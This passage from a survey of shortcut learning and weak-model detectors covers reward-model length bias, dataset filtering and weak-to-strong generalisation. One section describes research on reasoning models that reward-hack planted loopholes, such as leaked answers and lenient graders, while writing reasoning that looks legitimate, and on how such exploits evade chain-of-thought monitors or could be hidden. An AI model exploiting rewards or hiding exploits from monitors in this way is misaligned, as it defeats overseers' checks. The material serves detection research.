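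Using disagreements worked nearly as well as using true group labels, although the method still used some group labels to choose its settings. On MNLI, even balancing the groups added less than two points, so there was little to gain. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) uses no separate weak model. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the ordinary model's probability for the correct label, and corrects for class size. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.05 counts 37 times as much as one at p = 0.95.

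The improvement in the class-balanced row was puzzling, because the held-out data can be as biased as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of small to large groups in both sets and found that retraining generally helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The Waterbirds validation images are much better balanced than the training images. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier comparison had used a poor method of balancing the classes in ordinary training. The exponential weights help for the same reason, since they give small groups more influence.

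Last-layer retraining still requires finding bias-conflicting examples, but a small number is enough, and the rest of the network stays as it is. If a detector misses a shortcut, the data it selects will still be unbalanced with respect to that shortcut.

### Deciding whether mitigation is needed

Debiasing often lowers in-distribution accuracy, so it would be useful to know in advance whether a shortcut does any harm. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes to look at the angle between two linear probes, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. If their weight vectors are w_c and w_s, the measure is

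|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

A value near 0 means the model represents the shortcut separately from the task, and a high value means the two overlap. Singh fine-tuned two language models of about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one sentiment dataset capital letters marked negative examples, in another a speaker label indicated the answer, and in MNLI the shortcut was word overlap. When 99% of examples contained the shortcut, the measure was 0.28 and 0.23 for capital letters but below 0.01 for the speaker label. Penalizing the overlap between the shortcut and task directions improved accuracy on examples without the shortcut for capital letters and word overlap, but made no difference for the speaker label.

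The idea is plausible, but the evidence is shaky. All four reported improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which is unlikely for separate training runs on two models and two tasks, and the plots meant to show variation between runs are labeled "illustrative". Other plots in the paper show similar values for the speaker label and word overlap. The speaker label opened a gap of 14.0 points between Llama's accuracy with and without the shortcut, almost as large as the 15.0 points for word overlap, and Just Train Twice reduced that gap to 11.9. A low value for the speaker label would have led a user to leave a harmful shortcut alone.

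A side result from Singh is more useful for weak-model methods. With capital letters as the shortcut, the first stage of Just Train Twice found only 7 errors in 10,000 training examples, so the second stage had almost no examples to emphasise. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also warns that geometric analysis alone may not reveal spurious correlations.

Behavioural tests like those on Waterbirds give a more direct answer. A model that does well without the shortcut but badly when the shortcut is misleading has learned the task features but gives them the wrong weights, so retraining its last layer on balanced data may be enough. A model that does badly in both cases probably lacks the task features, as BERT did on divisibility, and debiasing alone is unlikely to help it. But it can be difficult to remove a shortcut completely. Kirichenko and colleagues note that when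 they blacked out the digit above a picture, a network could still treat the empty space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Both the behavioural tests and Singh's probes also require someone to have already identified the shortcut.

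## Weak detectors for language models, reward models and benchmarks

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that choose from a short list of labels and have well under a billion parameters. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, still uses NLI, a classification task. No one appears to have directly tested the full method on a large generative language model. In such a test, a small general-purpose model would guide the large one's training, and researchers would then check for shortcuts they had not named.

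Larger language models also learn shortcuts. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports that instruction-following models often reach high in-distribution accuracy through them when fine-tuned. Its remedy, which uses no weak model, splits the change that fine-tuning made to the weights into components ordered by size and deletes the smallest ones, which held most of the shortcut in the paper's experiments. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the shortcut in the largest component of such a change, so the two assumptions cannot both hold in general.

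Weak detectors have since been used in reward models, benchmark design and the monitoring of reasoning models, though many are weak in some way other than being small.

### Reward models and long answers

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. To train the reward model r, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training minimises

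−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

People choose the longer answer somewhat more than half the time, so a reward model can use length as a shortcut. This does more harm in reinforcement learning than in a classifier, because the language model learns to write whatever scores well, including padding. The reward model can also exaggerate the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly features such as length correlate with human choices and with reward models' choices, and suggests that the models often turn modest correlations in the training data into stronger preferences.

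*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the product of experts to length bias in reward models. For a pair of answers, multiplying two models' probabilities amounts to adding their score differences. Suppose a small expert scores the longer answer three points higher and the main model scores both equally. In ordinary training, the gradient on the main model's score difference would have size 0.50. With the expert included, it is 0.05 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.95 if they preferred the shorter one.

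Shen and colleagues weakened the small expert in several ways rather than giving it the length as a separate input. It had 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main expert, and a higher learning rate, which they expected to favour coarse patterns. They also added random noise to its word representations, which blurs the meaning of an answer but not its length. They trained both experts together and used only the main one to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

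The table gives the average length of answers from a LLaMA model that had already learned to follow instructions. The unit is probably characters, since answers could have at most 512 tokens.

| Test prompts | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts | Small expert as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 513 | 689 | 586 | 684 |
| rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 | 713 |

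The small expert alone lengthened answers almost as much as the ordinary reward model did, so it had learned the preference for longer answers. The product of experts prevented a little over half of the growth in length. Human judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary reward training 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 preferred them 60% of the time. The human judges compared only a limited number of answers.

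It is less clear whether the small expert learned only length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs in a test set from the same source, so always choosing the longer answer would be right 58% of the time. Shen and colleagues' biased expert was right 56.4% of the time with 560 million parameters and 66.7% with 7.1 billion, so the larger one must have learned much more than length. Shen and colleagues did not test for other shortcuts, so it remains unclear whether a small expert can remove reward-model biases that nobody has named.

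### Fitting the bias with a separate model

More recent methods usually specify the bias in advance. Zhao and colleagues use a small network whose only input is the length of the answer:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way, so that it learns the length bias.
2. Train the small network to produce an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
3. Train the reward model on the usual preference loss plus |ρ|, the size of the correlation between its scores and the small network's output. Switch between training the two models every eight steps, so that the small network keeps finding whatever link remains.

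The small network can learn a curved relationship between length and reward, whereas earlier methods assumed a straight line. The curve matters because the reward rose steeply with length for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. If no function of length correlates with the reward, the average reward is the same at every length. Equalizing the averages may go too far, since some long answers are better because they contain more information.

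After debiasing, accuracy fell on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and rose on the others. Overall accuracy fell slightly, as expected, since people chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. Zhao and colleagues also report less verbose answers and higher win rates after correcting the judge's own preference for length.

*CoLD* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It trains a bias estimator alongside the reward model, using a loss that encourages the estimator's output to correlate with step length and discourages the reward model's output from doing so. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) covers length, sycophancy and format, but requires a label for each bias, such as which of the two answers is longer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning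 with Guarantees* argues that such remedies, including the product of experts, generally handle a single bias that researchers must first identify.

The case closest to an unknown bias involves reward models that judge answers about images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three preference datasets. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on test data from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the same dataset by only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone predicted the preferred answer almost as well as the text and images together.

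Length explained only part of the text-only models' accuracy, which remained high after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. In one dataset, the rejected answers were good answers with invented details added, so descriptions irrelevant to the question became a sign of a bad answer.

Li and colleagues then used a text-only reward model as the detector and gave more weight to training pairs where it failed. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. This is good evidence that a detector can help a reward model without anyone listing the shortcuts. However, the detector is weak because it lacks the image, just as a hypothesis-only NLI model lacks the premise, and the researchers had to decide in advance that text should not be enough. Text alone is sometimes a legitimate basis for judging an answer, for instance when the answer contradicts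 itself.

### Deleting what simple classifiers can predict

Weak models can also change the test instead of the training. AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to build a benchmark of common-sense problems, deletes the examples that simple classifiers find predictable. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it on existing datasets. It works as follows:

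1. Fine-tune a large model on a small part of the dataset, use it to convert all other examples into features, and set that small part aside.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided that they exceed a threshold.
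5. Repeat until too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

The classifiers are simple, but their features come from a strong model, so they can detect fairly abstract patterns. Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa features to reduce SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 92,000:

| Accuracy on SNLI | Full dataset | Random training subset of 92,000 | After AFLite |
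|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that having less training data explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. Repeating the procedure also matters, because deleting the most predictable examples in one round with a single model left RoBERTa at 72.1%. The hypothesis-only score is still well above the one-third expected from guessing, so some shortcuts remain.

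Filtering can help training too. With a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on the non-entailed HANS pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 19.6%. Results on other NLI tests were mixed. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, an image network scored 10.4% when trained on the filtered 40% of ImageNet and 8.5% when trained on a random 40%. Training on the full data gave 20.6%, so the loss from removing so many images outweighed the benefit of filtering.

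The main objection to filtering is that an example may be predictable because it is a clear case of the task. Human accuracy on SNLI fell by ten points after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove all the examples that test a skill the task requires, because the filtering model already has that skill. A low score on the remaining examples is then weak evidence of how well a model does the whole task. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), AFLite usually deleted more than half of a validation set in the first round, and stronger filtering models tended to delete more. Filtering with a very capable model could therefore remove most of what a benchmark should measure.

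### Training on the test set

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a more targeted check for benchmarks about images and video. They divide the test questions into five parts, fine-tune a text-only model (Qwen2-7B) on four of them and score it on the fifth, then repeat until every question has a score. The model is given the questions and answer options but not the images or videos. They propose that designers do this before releasing a benchmark, not that developers train their products on test answers.

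They also score the same model before fine-tuning. The difference between the two scores separates patterns in the test set from what the model learned in pretraining, which AFLite does not do.

| Benchmark | Text-only model before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (vision tasks) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (filtered to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
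| VideoMME (questions about video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use question templates, which leave strong patterns. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them. On MMMU, the text-only model learned almost nothing from the test set, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o probably used general knowledge, and a detector trained on the test set's patterns would miss questions that can be answered that way.

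Models can learn these patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made from the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it was given the video and by 18.8 points when it was not, so most of the apparent progress did not require vision.

They then used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, targeting those whose answers were easy to predict. The fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic procedure based on AFLite widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

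The objection to AFLite applies here as well. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, which changed what the benchmark measures. A random forest, a simpler classifier with hand-built features, flagged largely different questions than the language model did, so the choice of detector also has a large effect. Neither detector can find a shortcut in the images themselves.

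### Limited effort instead of limited size

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reinforcement learning can teach them to exploit a loophole in the reward, such as an answer leaked in the prompt, while the written reasoning looks like a legitimate solution. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) detect such cases with TRACE, a method that assumes exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem.

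Wang and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at several points, force it to answer each time, and measure the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. If an honest solution earns an average reward of 0.1 until 80% of the reasoning is complete and 1 after that, its score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.9 at every point, for a score of 0.9. They flag a response if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

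This method uses the strong model itself, with its reasoning cut short, as the detector instead of a small model. A reasoning model that has to answer after a tenth of its reasoning, like a network that is too small for its task, has not done the necessary computation. If it still succeeds, there is probably an easier route to the answer. Like the undertrained copies of BERT, the truncated model automatically has the same knowledge and tendencies as the model under test. Reasoning length would not be a good measure of effort, because models that exploited loopholes still wrote long explanations.

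Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In mathematics, the correct answer appeared as the problem's ID number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In programming, the prompt contained a solution that the model was not supposed to use, or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else". They compared the F1 score of TRACE with the scores of large language models that checked the full reasoning for cheating.

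For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter or half of the training problems had a loophole.

TRACE can also help people find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues grouped responses by TRACE score alone and asked a language model to compare the two groups. The language model identified the leaked ID numbers, but not when the groups came from the monitor's judgements. This is one of the few demonstrations in which a weak detector led to a description of the shortcut, although the loophole was artificial and simple.

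Like other weak detectors, the method depends on the loophole being easier than the task. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, models took longer to exploit it but eventually earned almost full reward. An exploit that takes several steps of reasoning should be harder to detect by truncation, but here the models tended to write the extra steps down, and the large monitor could find them.

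TRACE also cannot assess a model that gives no reasoning, and it is unsuitable for problems that a model can answer at once or guess from a few options. A model that keeps reasoning after it has reached the right answer will get a high score without cheating. If the model already exploited loopholes before reinforcement learning, the threshold will be too high. Wang and colleagues used TRACE only for detection. They expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hide the exploit until the end of the reasoning, but did not test this.

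### Learning from the weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation also pairs a weak model with a strong one, but for the opposite purpose. The strong model stands in for future AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. It trains on the weak model's labels and can end up better than this teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after learning from a teacher with 70%.

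Suppose a weak model relies on backgrounds and classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. In debiasing, the strong model still learns the correct label, "waterbird", but in weak-to-strong training nobody has the correct label, so the strong model learns the weak model's label, "landbird".

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested teachers that had learned such shortcuts. They used Waterbirds and three other image datasets, and trained only the final classifier of each pretrained network. They varied the share of bias-conflicting images separately in the teacher's labelled data and in the unlabelled data that the teacher labelled for the student.

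When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student did better the more balanced its own images were. When the teacher was trained on biased data, the student outperformed it if the student's images were equally biased, but this advantage shrank as the images became more balanced. This is probably because a biased teacher often mislabels bias-conflicting images, so adding more of them gives the student more wrong labels. Balancing the data is a standard remedy when the labels are correct, but it can make the student worse when the labels come from a biased model.

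Their theory for a simplified regression problem predicts this. Let η_teacher, η_student and η_test be the shares of bias-conflicting examples in the three datasets. If the two models represent the shortcut in unrelated ways, its contribution to the error is proportional to

teacher: (η_test − η_teacher)²

student: (η_student − η_teacher)²

With shares of 0.4 for the teacher, 0.1 for the student and 0.5 in the test, the error from the shortcut is 0.01 for the teacher and 0.09 for the student. This ninefold difference can outweigh the student's other advantages.

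To address this, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using the generalised cross-entropy loss. The loss limits the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability, whereas Learning from Failure uses it to make a weak model more biased. Compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 21% on Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets. Keeping the confident examples therefore helps when the labels are unreliable, whereas debiasing with correct labels gives those examples less weight.

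None of these experiments used language models, so there is no direct evidence on whether a large language model would adopt a weak teacher's shortcuts. Related work shows that a large language model can copy a weak teacher's other errors. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that training directly on weak labels passes on the teacher's bias. In one example, a weak model answered a film question in the style of a pirate but named the wrong actor. Instead of training GPT-3.5 on the weak model's answers, the researchers showed it several of them and asked it to answer the question itself. It kept the style and named the right actor.

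*Trust Functions* (2026) instead filters the weak labels, using a network trained to predict from the teacher's internal representations whether each label is correct. If a shortcut works throughout the filter's training data, nothing in that training teaches the filter to reject labels based on the shortcut. Like the debiasing methods, it would need examples where the shortcut fails.
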